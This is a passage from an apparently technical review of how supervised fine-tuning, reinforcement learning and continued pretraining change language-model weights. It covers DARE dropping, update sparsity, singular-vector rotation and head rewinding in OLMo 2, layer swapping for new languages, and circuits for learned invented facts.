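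Deng and colleagues tested the effect of size more directly. They fine-tuned models with a penalty that pulls each weight towards its base value, then applied DARE. For BERT on a test of grammatical acceptability, dropping 99% of the changes cut the score from 56.2 to 4.3 after ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 59.3 to 57.2 after fine-tuning with the penalty. For a small Qwen model trained on mathematics, accuracy fell sharply at a 90% drop rate without the penalty but held up at 99% with a suitable one. The kind of training was the same in each pair, so it can't be the only thing that determines how many changes can be dropped. Applying the same penalty during CPT would be a good test of whether smaller CPT changes can be dropped too.

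Large changes can also be redundant even if DARE fails on them. MetaMath-Llemma-7B was trained on Proof-Pile-2, a large mathematical collection, and on question-answer pairs, and its changes averaged 0.017 in size. Deng and colleagues compared random dropping with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest changes, and WANDA, which also accounts for the size of the inputs.

| Method, GSM8K accuracy | 10% dropped | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | 60% dropped |
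|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARE | 51.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random dropping without rescaling | 52.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Magnitude pruning | 63.0 | 61.0 | 47.5 | 32.0 |
| WANDA | 63.0 | 62.5 | 54.5 | 32.5 |

This model scored 64.5 with no changes dropped. Dropping the least important 30% of its changes barely lowered the score, but dropping a random 30% ruined its performance. Deng and colleagues describe the loss at 50% as minimal, but the score fell by 10 points or more.

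The variance formula explains much of the contrast. If the changes follow a bell curve, the smallest 30% make up only about 1.5% of the total squared size. Removing them causes an expected squared error of about 1.5%, assuming the inputs are of similar size and the signs are random. DARE at the same rate causes an error of $0.3/0.7$, or 43%. But at high drop rates on small changes, Yu and colleagues found DARE better than magnitude pruning in most cases, probably because the many small changes that pruning removes have a substantial combined effect.

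CPT changes can be compressed in other ways. Borodin and colleagues could remove half of the singular values (the strengths of the separate directions that make up a matrix) from the CPT changes of a 7-billion-weight model, though the changes were not redundant enough for methods like DARE, which drops changes at random. The failure of random dropping therefore doesn't show that every change made by CPT is necessary.

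### Droppable changes and where they are

A successful DARE test shows that SFT's changes are redundant, but not that they are absent or confined to one part of the network. DARE drops changes at the same rate throughout the network. At a drop rate of 90%, a head in Llama-2-7B keeps around 210,000 of its weight changes, each multiplied by ten, so on average each of its four matrices gives the same output for a given input as it did before DARE. If SFT had strengthened a translation head, the head would probably still be stronger after DARE.

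The method could work equally well whether SFT changed every head a little or mostly changed a few. Testing whether a particular head's changes matter requires removing all of them, as rewinding does, without adjusting the other changes to compensate. The fact that many changes can be discarded is therefore only weak evidence that SFT leaves attention heads unchanged.

Yu and colleagues also tried dropping 10% of the complete weights instead of the changes made by SFT. WizardMath-13B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 64.2 to 0.4, and WizardLM-13B's instruction-following score fell from 67.2 to 8.6. They took these results to confirm that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and that SFT unlocks abilities instead of introducing them.

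The experiment shows that the models still need their base weights. But complete weights are usually much larger than SFT changes, so dropping them adds much more noise, whatever information they hold. Small changes can also carry new information. If SFT taught a model an invented person's birthplace, the fact might be spread over so many weight changes that a random tenth of them, rescaled, would still produce it. Testing whether SFT adds knowledge requires facts that the base model doesn't know.

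### Sparse and dense updates

SFT changes can be droppable even though nearly every weight has moved. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, measured update sparsity, the share of weights that training leaves unchanged:

$$\mathrm{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of changed weights}}{\text{number of weights}} .$$

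The paper counts a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than $10^{-5}$. In three public SFT models, two based on Llama 3.1 and one on Qwen2.5-Math, only 6% to 15% of the weights were unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which in the paper includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), left at least 68.5% of the weights unchanged in each of the ten models in the main comparison. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained directly from the base model with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86% of the weights were unchanged.

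SFT updates were therefore dense, while reinforcement learning updates were sparse. But Mukherjee and colleagues found that the data mattered more than the training method. The main factor seemed to be whether the model already gave high probability to the text it was learning from.

| Training | Text already likely under the model? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | no | 6.8% |
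| SFT on selected samples from the model itself, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | yes | 91.2% |
| Repeated rounds of sampling and SFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | yes | 69.4% |
| DPO, Zephyr-7B-beta | no | 7.7% |
| DPO after SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 81.4% |

The explanation is plausible, since a model needs little adjustment to predict text it would have produced anyway. But most of the comparisons use public checkpoints, which differ in more than the origin of their training text. In one of the controlled experiments, removing the penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to those of its starting point barely changed sparsity, which was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

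Numerical precision probably explains some of the sparsity, because a weight can receive many updates and still count as unchanged. All the models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about half that distance before the saved value changes. This takes roughly 120 steps in the same direction at the learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ that Mukherjee and colleagues used for DPO, and about three at $2 \times 10^{-5}$, the rate in several of Chatterjee and colleagues' SFT runs.

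For some models, the share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance. Tightening it from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-8}$ lowers the share from 81% to 52% in one model trained by reinforcement learning, and from 96% to 72% in another. The appendix also lists a model with only 53% unchanged at the standard tolerance, well below the headline minimum. The contrast with 6% to 15% for SFT remains large.

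SFT does not always change most of a model's weights. In Yu and colleagues' data, at least 60% of the sampled weights in Llama-2-13b-code-alpaca did not change at all. In WizardCoder-Python-13B, compared with Code Llama, most changes were nonzero, but nearly 60% were smaller than 0.0001.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates from DPO and PRIME, another reinforcement learning method, were similarly sparse across all layers and matrices, except that the layer-normalisation weights hardly changed at all. The change to each matrix also had over 99% of the maximum rank. It therefore affected almost every direction the matrix can represent, so a sparse update can alter every attention head.

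To test whether the unchanged weights mattered, the researchers repeated training with those weights frozen. The new models did as well as or better than the originals, with an average score of 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME. For DPO, 94.0% of the new model's weights matched the original's, and for PRIME, 90.5% did. All of them matched at a looser tolerance of $10^{-4}$, but this is weak evidence because many changes from fine-tuning are smaller than that. The test scores are better evidence that training can work without updating the frozen weights.

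The set of weights that training changes is only partly reproducible. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed had about 60% of their changed weights in common (a Jaccard index of about 0.43), compared with 37% expected by chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure CPT. If their explanation is right, CPT on an unfamiliar language should change most weights, and so should SFT on answers that the model would not have written. The translation study used human translations for SFT, many of which were probably unlikely under Llama-2-7B. So most of the weights in the crucial heads may have changed, even though the heads' importance scores looked almost the same.

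## Attention heads in OLMo 2 after continued pretraining on four domains

To find out which attention heads change most during CPT and whether the model needs those changes, Borodin and colleagues trained OLMo 2 models on mathematics, instruction data, code and web text. They compared the heads before and after training, then reset heads to their old weights to see whether performance fell. Counting changed weights would have shown only how widely training spread its updates. The study had no ordinary SFT run, and the conference slides leave SFT's effects on these measures to future work. But the instruction data consist largely of prompts and answers, so the experiments help to separate the effects of the data's form from those of the rest of the training recipe.

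### The training runs

Borodin and colleagues started from released OLMo 2 checkpoints with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights, each pretrained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens. They continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens, or 10 billion for the largest model. They also pretrained their own 1-billion-weight models on 20 to 400 billion tokens to see how the length of initial pretraining affects continued pretraining.

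| Domain | Data in the 20-billion-token run | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | DolminoMath, mostly synthetic problems and solutions | GSM8K |
| Instruction data | FLAN (existing datasets rewritten as instructions) and Stack Exchange, half each | DROP, questions about a passage |
| Code | StarCoder | HumanEval |
| Text | filtered web pages, similar to the pretraining data | three general language tests |

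The learning rate fell from $4 \times 10^{-5}$ to zero. The other settings were the same as in pretraining, so runs of the same model with the same budget differ only in their data.

The code run was preliminary. It raised the smallest model's HumanEval score only from 4% to 9%, and the comparisons between heads use the other three domains. About 60% of the tokens in the mathematics data come from one synthetic set of school-level problems with answers, and the data also include GSM8K's own training questions. So part of the gain on GSM8K probably comes from practice on the same kind of question.

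### Singular values and singular vectors

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along the direction $u_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and produces an output along $v_i$. The left singular vectors $u_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the right singular vectors $v_i$. In the 1-billion-weight model, a head's query matrix has 2,048 rows and 128 columns, so it has 128 singular values. Its left singular vectors are the directions in the residual stream that affect the head's queries.

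Suppose a small matrix turns the input $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_2, 3x_1)$. Its singular values are 3 and 1, because it triples one coordinate and doesn't scale the other. If training changes the output to $(x_1, 3x_2)$, the singular values and left singular vectors stay the same, but the right singular vectors swap, so the matrix now triples $x_2$ instead of $x_1$.

To measure how far the vectors have turned, Borodin and colleagues calculate the agreement between each left singular vector before training, $u_i$, and each one afterwards, $u'_j$:

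$$A_{ij} = |u_i \cdot u'_j| .$$

The agreement is 1 if the two vectors lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. For each vector, the researchers take either its agreement with the vector of the same rank or its highest agreement with any vector. The first version falls when two singular values swap ranks, even if every direction stays the same. Both versions use only left vectors, so neither would detect the change in the example above.

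CPT barely changed the singular values but did rotate the vectors. As a test, Borodin and colleagues transplanted the old singular values into the trained model:

$$\widetilde{W} = U_{\mathrm{trained}}\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{pretrained}}\,V_{\mathrm{trained}}^\top .$$

Accuracy on GSM8K stayed the same because continued pretraining hadn't changed the singular values enough to affect it. The model does depend on these values, since shuffling all of them reduced its quality almost to zero.

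This pattern may not be specific to continued pretraining. For a small weight change $\Delta W$, each singular value moves by about $u_i^\top \Delta W v_i$, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the corresponding singular vectors. A query matrix in the smallest model has 262,144 entries but only 128 singular values, so if the change were random, only about 0.05% of its squared size would change the singular values. Almost any small update, whatever the training data, would therefore leave the singular values nearly fixed and mainly change the singular vectors.

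Borodin and colleagues also found that the singular vectors that rotated most had singular values in narrow peaks, where many values lie close together. Vectors with nearly equal singular values rotate easily, even when the matrix changes little. For example, if a 2×2 matrix has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, adding 0.001 to both zeros turns its singular vectors by less than 0.1 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 1.001 and 1, the same change turns them by about 32 degrees. Borodin and colleagues take the rotations as a sign that CPT's learning is concentrated at the peaks, but showing this would require comparing CPT's changes with random changes of the same size.

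### Uneven changes across heads

After 4 trillion tokens of initial pretraining, continued pretraining changed the attention heads very unevenly. Some query matrices rotated a lot in every domain, others rotated mainly in one, and a small group of heads accounted for most of the change. Borodin and colleagues call this head heterogeneity. They found the same pattern in the models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

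In a model with only 20 billion tokens of pretraining, the changes were more even. The researchers suggest that longer pretraining gives heads a more specialised structure, which helps the model adapt to a new domain. Their evidence is that the singular values of attention heads start to form several distinct peaks at around 100 billion tokens, and that models with longer pretraining did better at mathematics after the same continued pretraining.

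The relative length of the CPT run could also explain the difference. CPT doubled the number of training tokens for the model with the short pretraining but added 0.5% for the other. Heads that are still developing may all change regardless of what the new data contain. A CPT run scaled to the length of pretraining would help separate the two explanations.

The MLP layers showed a more regular pattern, with larger weight changes (measured by Frobenius norm) in later layers in every domain. This trend also became clearer with longer pretraining. The text domain produced the smallest changes in both attention and MLP matrices, as expected for data so similar to the pretraining text.

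### Rewinding heads

To find out which changes were necessary, Borodin and colleagues rewound heads by resetting their query, key, value and output matrices to the pretrained weights. They also reset the small scaling factors applied to each head's queries and keys. Rewinding any one head changed performance by less than two percentage points on average, and sometimes improved it.

To decide which heads to rewind first, they subtract a head's change under text CPT from its change under the target domain. For head $h$, the score is

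$$s_h = \mathrm{scale}\big(\|W_h^{\mathrm{target}} - W_h^{\mathrm{pretrained}}\|_F\big) - \mathrm{scale}\big(\|W_h^{\mathrm{text}} - W_h^{\mathrm{pretrained}}\|_F\big),$$

where

$$\mathrm{scale}(x) = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

puts the changes in each domain on a scale from 0 to 1. Heads with low scores go first.

Suppose the changes range from 1 to 5 under mathematics and from 0.5 to 2.5 under text. A head that changes by 4 under mathematics and 2 under text scores $0.75 - 0.75 = 0$. Another that changes by 3 under mathematics and 0.7 under text scores $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$. The first head is rewound earlier, even though it changes more under mathematics, because it also changes a lot under text. One weakness of this scaling is that a single head with an extreme change can push the other heads' scaled changes towards zero.

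With this ranking, rewinding about 15% of the heads improved the mathematics score of the 7-billion-weight model by up to 4%. This is also the ranking that let the researchers reset up to 60% of heads without a significant loss. Their slides also give a weaker result, a gain of 2% and a limit of 25%, probably for the smallest model. Rewinding also helped larger models:

| Model | Test | Largest gain |
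|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics CPT | GSM8K | 4% |
| 13B, mathematics CPT | MATH-500 | 2.2% |
| Released OLMo 2 13B after CPT | GSM8K | 6.3% |
| Released OLMo 2 32B after CPT | GSM8K | 3.6% |

The 32-billion-parameter model still scored higher than the fully trained version when all of its heads were reset to their pretrained weights. Any gain from CPT on GSM8K therefore didn't require the changes to the heads, and changes to the MLP layers and other weights must have been enough. In the translation experiments, by contrast, changes to heads were sufficient, since tuning 64 heads of Llama-2-7B matched full SFT.

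The gains are probably overstated, because the researchers picked the best point on each curve using the same test that measures the improvement. They resampled the test five times and estimated the noise in the 7-billion-weight model's GSM8K score (69.8%) at 0.5 points. But GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error should be about 1.3 points. All the repeats used fixed checkpoints, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The finding that restoring most heads to their old weights does little harm is more secure than the exact size of any improvement.

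### How well weight changes identify important heads

Borodin and colleagues concluded that simple properties of the weight matrices ranked heads little better than chance. They tested each ranking by rewinding heads in ascending and then descending order and measuring the area between the two performance curves, which is larger when the order matters more.

| Ranking | 1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
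| Effect of rewinding each head alone | 19.1 | 5.0 |
| Difference in vector agreement, mathematics minus text | 11.7 | 5.1 |
| Difference in scaled weight changes, mathematics minus text | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| Vector agreement under mathematics | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Size of weight change under mathematics | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Fit of the pretrained singular values to a power law | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 |

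Their conclusion clearly holds only for the last measure before random order, which uses the pretrained weights alone. In the 7-billion-weight model, ranking heads by the plain size of their weight change worked almost as well as testing each head individually. Subtracting the change from training on text helped a lot in the smaller model but only modestly in the larger one. For the best ranking in the 7-billion-weight model, the average gap between the curves was about 0.06 in accuracy (the area divided by 100). The order matters less because so many heads can be rewound safely.

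The individual test misses heads that can substitute for each other, which may be why the ranking by scaled weight changes beat it in the larger model.

To look for redundancy within the changes, Borodin and colleagues decomposed each $\Delta W$ by SVD and removed its smallest singular values. Removing half of them from the 7-billion-weight model, or 70% from the 13-billion-weight model, caused no measurable drop on GSM8K. The smallest model lost about 10% of its accuracy when 30% were removed. However, removing half of the singular values takes away much less than half of the change. In a random square matrix, the smaller half contains only about 11% of the total squared size.

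### Prompts and answers under a CPT recipe

The run on instruction data is the most useful one for comparing CPT with SFT. It used the same model, budget and learning rate as the run on text, but changed the query matrices more, about as visibly as the run on mathematics did. Training on prompts and answers can therefore change attention heads. The amount of change seems to depend more on how far the data differ from what the model has already learned than on their format, though the two runs differ in both content and format.

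If this carries over to translation, the small shift after SFT in Llama-2-7B was probably due less to the paired format than to the shorter training, computing the loss only on answers, or how path patching measures importance. Borodin and colleagues measured weights, so their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

The rewinding results suggest that the changes to heads mattered little in this domain too. In the 7-billion-weight model, rewinding heads had only a minor effect on DROP under any of the planned rankings, although random orders gave quite variable results. In the 13-billion-weight model, the researchers could rewind over 60% of heads without lowering the score on SQuAD. Both tests measure reading comprehension, and changes to heads might matter more for following instructions in general.

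The instruction run is still far from typical SFT, since it used 20 billion tokens and computed the loss on the prompts too. But the difference in how far the weights could move is smaller than the difference in token count. At about 4.2 million tokens per batch, the 7-billion-weight model took roughly 4,800 steps. Its learning rates, added up over those steps, come to about 0.095, only about four times the sum for SFT on 150,000 pairs.

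Borodin and colleagues also averaged the weights of the model trained on instruction data and the model trained on mathematics, in different proportions. When the base model had been pretrained for a long time, the averaged models performed better than a straight-line trade-off between the two tests would predict. When it had been pretrained on only 20 billion tokens, they performed worse than predicted. In both cases, training on a mixture of the two kinds of data worked better than averaging. So the changes from instruction data and mathematics don't seriously conflict in a well-trained model, even though they affect some of the same heads.

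### The same measures after fine-tuning

He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, ran a similar transplant test on fine-tuned models. They replaced the singular values of instruct models with those of the base models, multiplied by a constant where needed. The constant was 1 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, so the test was essentially the same as Borodin and colleagues'. GSM8K accuracy went from 34.7% to 34.9% for Llama and from 94.2% to 94.1% for Qwen. By this measure, CPT on 20 billion tokens and the training of these instruct models look similar.

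The results differ for a much longer CPT run. As a control, He and Cao compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they describe as two base models with different pretraining data. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* that the mathematics models came from CPT of the general Qwen2.5 models on over 1 trillion tokens. The control therefore compares a model before and after CPT, with at least 50 times as much training as Borodin and colleagues used.

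The table gives the average ratio between the singular values of two models, with the standard deviation across values and layers. It covers the largest 90% of the values.

| Ratio of singular values | Training between the models | Query matrices | Output matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | CPT (before to after) | 0.67 ± 0.17 | 0.63 ± 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to its base | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.907 ± 0.005 | 0.904 ± 0.004 |
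| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to the same base | SFT on long worked reasoning | 0.971 ± 0.013 | 1.355 ± 0.006 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | SFT on long worked reasoning | 1.004 ± 0.018 | 1.411 ± 0.019 |

The long CPT run raised the singular values by roughly half on average, though the increases varied widely. The later training of the instruct model shrank nearly all of them by 9% to 10%. Replacing the instruct model's singular values with the general model's reduced its scores on all four tests to zero. Part of this drop could come from the overall scale, since the transplanted values were about a third too small and He and Cao didn't correct for that.

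This contrast between CPT and fine-tuning is within one family of models, but the amount of training again differs enormously. It shows that CPT can change singular values substantially, so their stability in OLMo 2 may depend on the runs being short.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, could explain much of the uniform shrinkage. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the small instruct model on at least 2.5 million examples for three passes, in batches of 128. If each example was a separate sequence, training took nearly 59,000 steps, and the learning rates across those steps add up to about 0.6. A weight decay of 0.1, the setting in OLMo 2, would then shrink the weights by about 6%. That sum of learning rates is about six times the sum for Borodin and colleagues' CPT run on the 7-billion-weight model, so the learning rates don't always limit weight changes more in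 SFT than in CPT.

The distilled models weren't trained with reinforcement learning, so they are better evidence about SFT than the instruct models. The distilled models' output matrices had singular values around 40% larger than those of the base models, while the other matrices changed little in scale. With the same attention pattern and values, a head would therefore add a considerably larger vector to the residual stream. All four distilled models that He and Cao compared with their base models showed this effect, but all four came from DeepSeek, so the cause may be specific to DeepSeek's training.

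He and Cao also found that fine-tuning rotates the left and right singular vectors by nearly the same amount. They summarise the new matrix as

$$W_{\mathrm{trained}} \approx (U_{\mathrm{base}}Q)\,(\alpha\Sigma_{\mathrm{base}})\,(V_{\mathrm{base}}Q)^\top,$$

where $Q$ is a shared rotation and $\alpha$ a single scaling factor. They saw this throughout their own SFT run, five passes over a small set of reasoning problems, and also after reinforcement learning. They conclude that different kinds of fine-tuning have equivalent effects on the weights.

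A shared rotation may also be a general property of small changes. Let $E_{ij} = u_i^\top \Delta W v_j$, and let $R^U_{ij}$ and $R^V_{ij}$ be the small rotations between vectors $i$ and $j$ on the left and right. For a square matrix, to first order,

$$R^U_{ij} + R^V_{ij} = \frac{E_{ij}+E_{ji}}{\sigma_j-\sigma_i}, \qquad R^U_{ij} - R^V_{ij} = \frac{E_{ij}-E_{ji}}{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}.$$

If two singular values are 1.00 and 1.01, the first denominator is 0.01 and the second is 2.01. With a random change, the sum of the rotations would typically be about 200 times their difference, so the two sides would rotate by almost the same amount. He and Cao's control can't rule this out, because its trillion tokens of CPT produced a far larger change than SFT did. A random change as small as the one from SFT would be a better control.

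The same formula helps explain why the leading singular vectors move least, since their singular values tend to lie further apart. He and Cao observed this pattern after fine-tuning, and *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) reports it for query, key and value matrices in language models, with less agreement among lower-ranked vectors.

He and Cao then tested the shared rotation by changing the attention matrices. Restoring the old right vectors while keeping the new left ones reduced every score to zero. When they rotated the old right vectors to match the left ones, the small Qwen instruct model recovered to 84.5% on GSM8K, compared with 85.1% originally. This shows that the two sets of vectors have to stay matched, but not that the rotation contains what the model learned in fine-tuning. He and Cao did not run a control with all the attention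 matrices reset to their base weights. In OLMo 2 32B, resetting every head preserved the GSM8K gains from CPT, so the fine-tuned Qwen model might also do well without its changes to attention.

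## Continued pretraining on a new language and on new facts

Borodin and colleagues trained OLMo 2 on domains that were largely covered in its earlier training, such as mathematics and English web pages. A new language could require different changes. In *Disentangling Continued Pre-Training*, Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied how CPT teaches a second language to models of several sizes and architectures, using languages from different families and scripts. They concluded that layers near the input and output adapt to the new language's tokens, while the layers that solve tasks, which they call the semantic hub, keep their abilities. Their main evidence is that swapping half of the weights between a base model and its CPT version lowered performance by only 0.3%.

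### How a layer swap works

The idea of a hub comes from earlier research on how models process different languages. *Positional Cognitive Specialization* (2026) describes three stages. Early layers interpret the input language, middle layers work on a representation that is shared between languages or close to that of the model's dominant language, and late layers produce the output language. A model could therefore learn Irish without changing its middle layers if its early layers learned to turn Irish text into vectors that the middle layers can already use, and its late layers learned to turn the results back into Irish.

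Layer swapping began as a way to combine fine-tuned models. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024), the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on a target language and another on mathematics in English. They built a model with the outer layers of the language copy and the middle layers of the mathematics copy. They also averaged the two copies' weights in a few layers where the outer and middle layers met, but this brought no statistically significant benefit.

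With a base model and its CPT version, a swap can go as follows:

1. Choose a block of layers, such as layers 9 to 24 out of 32.
2. Copy all the weights in that block from the base model into the CPT model.
3. Test the resulting hybrid on the same tasks as the two original models, without further training.
4. Repeat with blocks of other sizes and positions.

The hybrid's weights in layer $l$ are

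$$W_l^{\mathrm{hybrid}} = W_l^{\mathrm{base}} + m_l\,\Delta W_l ,$$

where $\Delta W_l$ is the change from CPT and $m_l$ is 0 for the swapped layers and 1 for the rest. The swap is therefore the same operation as rewinding, applied to whole layers instead of heads. In a model like Llama-2-7B, half of the weights would be about 17 of the 32 layers.

### What a successful swap shows

A loss of 0.3% is impressive only if CPT had raised the scores substantially. The share of the gain that survives the swap is

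$$R = \frac{s_{\mathrm{hybrid}} - s_{\mathrm{base}}}{s_{\mathrm{CPT}} - s_{\mathrm{base}}} .$$

Suppose the CPT model scores 60 on a test in Irish and the hybrid scores 59.8. The hybrid keeps 99% of the gain from CPT if the base model scored 40, but only 60% if the base model scored 59.5. On an English test where CPT didn't change the score, a small drop in the hybrid's score would show that the layers still work together, but not where the model learned Irish.

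The amount of training matters too. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* notes that its copies were trained only briefly, so their internal representations wouldn't have diverged much. Almost any swap between two nearly identical models will do little harm. A good control is to swap the same number of weights in the outer layers, which should reduce performance much more if the location of the changes matters.

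Layers trained separately don't always fit together so easily. The method in *ELO* (2026) trains two layers on a new language and puts them back in the original model, but then needs an alignment step that trains the whole model on another gigabyte of data.

A successful swap shows that the two sets of layers are interchangeable for the tested tasks. Their weights may differ, and they may behave differently on other tasks. For example, Irish web pages contain facts about Irish towns and politicians, and the middle layers might store some of these. Restoring the old middle layers would then remove those facts, but a reading test that supplies all the necessary information wouldn't detect the loss. The restored layers' activations can also differ from those in the base model, because the early layers now give them different inputs.

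Failed swaps are harder to interpret, because they may mean only that neighbouring layers have adapted to each other. Suppose training doubles the vector that layer 10 adds along some direction and halves layer 11's sensitivity to that direction. The two changes cancel out, so layer 11's response stays the same. Restoring only layer 10 halves that response and restoring only layer 11 doubles it, but restoring both leaves it unchanged.

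### Training only the outer layers

Even if a trained model works without the changes to its middle layers, those changes may have helped the outer layers learn. Freezing the middle layers throughout training is a more direct test.

*Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025) uses LayRA, which trains only selected layers at the beginning and end of the network. It builds on LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices. Models trained with LayRA learned the new languages better than those trained with ordinary LoRA and forgot less. *Positional Cognitive Specialization* also recommends training only the outermost layers, about a quarter of the total when data are scarce, and reports results within 2% to 3% of training the whole model. So extensive changes to the middle layers don't seem necessary for learning a language, at least with the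 amount of training in these experiments.

*The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters* (2024) found a less clear division. It studied adapters, which are small trainable modules added throughout a pretrained model. Skipping several of them did not reduce performance, but the last few were crucial. Predictions decoded from the intermediate layers were mostly tokens of the original language until the target language emerged abruptly near the end. Even so, the researchers concluded that most layers contributed gradually to the adaptation. Adaptation also worked noticeably better for French and German than for Hebrew and Arabic, so results for one language may not carry over to another with a different script.

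The position of the shared representation may also depend on the architecture. In *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly models represent the same sentences in English and 13 other languages. In ordinary transformers, the similarity rose smoothly towards the middle layers and fell in the last ones. In models that alternate attention with recurrent layers, which carry earlier text forward in a compressed state, the similarity changed abruptly around the attention layers. Middle layers that are safe to swap in one kind of model might therefore not be safe to swap in the other.

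### Attention and MLP layers

Tran and colleagues found that, within layers, attention adapted more than the MLP blocks. Attention weights changed more, and their changes correlated more strongly with language-specific neurons (those that respond mainly to one language). Replacing the attention components also substantially reduced performance. Bandarkar and colleagues cite this study as one of several in which attention updates mattered much more than MLP updates for transfer between languages.

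Comparing weight changes in the attention and MLP blocks gives results that depend on the measure. In Llama-2-7B, each layer's MLP block has about twice as many weights as its attention block. If every weight changed by the same amount, the Frobenius norm of the MLP changes would be about 1.4 times that of the attention changes. A larger total change in attention would therefore be stronger evidence that attention changed more than a larger change per weight would be.

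The correlation with language-specific neurons is weaker evidence about what attention does. If the neurons and the weight changes are both concentrated in the earliest and latest layers, they will correlate across layers even without a direct connection.

The replacement test is the most informative, but a failed swap is ambiguous because the MLP blocks may have adapted to the new attention weights. Transplanting the CPT model's attention into the base model would help. If the base model then handled the new language much better, the attention changes would be enough to produce at least part of the gain.

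The result also differs from that of Borodin and colleagues, who could undo up to 60% of the head updates in OLMo 2 without measurable harm. A model already trained on English may be able to learn more mathematics mainly through its MLP layers, whereas a new language also changes which tokens belong together and how word order conveys meaning, so attention would have to adapt. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different tests and replaced different sets of components.

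Larger changes in attention weights don't necessarily produce larger changes in activations. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) compared versions of a base model before and after an update and found that attention activations stayed similar in corresponding layers, while MLP activations differed. The updates may not have involved a new language.

According to the hub account, CPT should have left Llama-2-7B's abilities largely in place in layers 12 to 20, which contained most of the crucial translation heads, yet the heatmaps appeared to change considerably. Changes in the early layers could explain this by altering the heads' inputs, and changes in later layers could alter how the model uses their outputs. Researchers could check by restoring layers 12 to 20 of the CPT model to their base weights and repeating the path patching. If the heatmap still differed from the base model's,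 changes to the weights of the crucial heads in those layers couldn't be the cause.

### Teaching models invented biographies

Learning a fact is a narrower task than learning a language, and researchers can control exactly which facts are new. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) used continued pretraining to teach models invented details about 50,000 people, then traced the circuits that recalled those details.

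Each invented person had a birth date, city, university, university subject and employer. For example, Liora Shane Driscoll lives in Newport News and works at Google. Ou and colleagues wrote these details into short biographies, using 50 templates for each kind of fact. People appeared between 1 and 27 times, most of them rarely, in a corpus of about 10 million tokens.

A fifth of the knowledge consisted of invented details about celebrities whose names very probably appeared in the models' pretraining data. Ou and colleagues call this relevant new knowledge. The rest was about invented people, and they call this completely new knowledge.

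They trained four models on next-token prediction and extracted circuits at successive checkpoints:

1. For a given kind of fact, take 300 people from the training corpus and write prompts such as "Liora Shane Driscoll lives in the city of".
2. Pair each prompt with one about another person whose name has the same number of tokens.
3. Use EAP-IG to estimate how much each connection affects the logit difference between the two people's cities.
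4. Keep a fixed number of the most important connections, enough for the circuit to reach over 70% of the full model's performance.
5. Test the circuit alone on other prompts, counting an answer as correct if its first token is among the ten most likely.

The number of connections (edges) differed between models. In the table, the turning point is the pass over the data after which the circuits changed more slowly.

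| Model | Weights | Passes over the data | Edges kept | Share of all edges | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 25 | 8,000 | 25% | pass 7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 15 | 20,000 | 8.6% | pass 4 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 10 | 50,000 | 6.7% | pass 1 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 7 | 50,000 | 5.6% | pass 1 |

The corpus is small, but training on it could still change the weights a lot. GPT-2 Small trained at a constant learning rate of 0.001 and made about 1,900 updates, with batches of 32 sequences accumulated over 4 steps. The learning rates summed over all updates come to about 1.9, which is 20 times the sum for the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model on 20 billion tokens. The sum for TinyLlama is only about 0.12, so the turning points for GPT-2 Small and TinyLlama come from very different training runs.

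### How the circuits changed

In all four models, the circuits' nodes (attention heads and MLP layers) and the edges between them became steadily more similar to those of the final circuit. This is weak evidence that the circuits became stable, because the final checkpoint matches itself perfectly, so similarity to it tends to rise towards the end even if the circuits keep drifting. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints would be a better test.

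The overlap expected by chance also differs between models. Two random sets of 8,000 edges in GPT-2 Small would have a Jaccard index of 0.14, compared with 0.035 for sets of 50,000 in TinyLlama.

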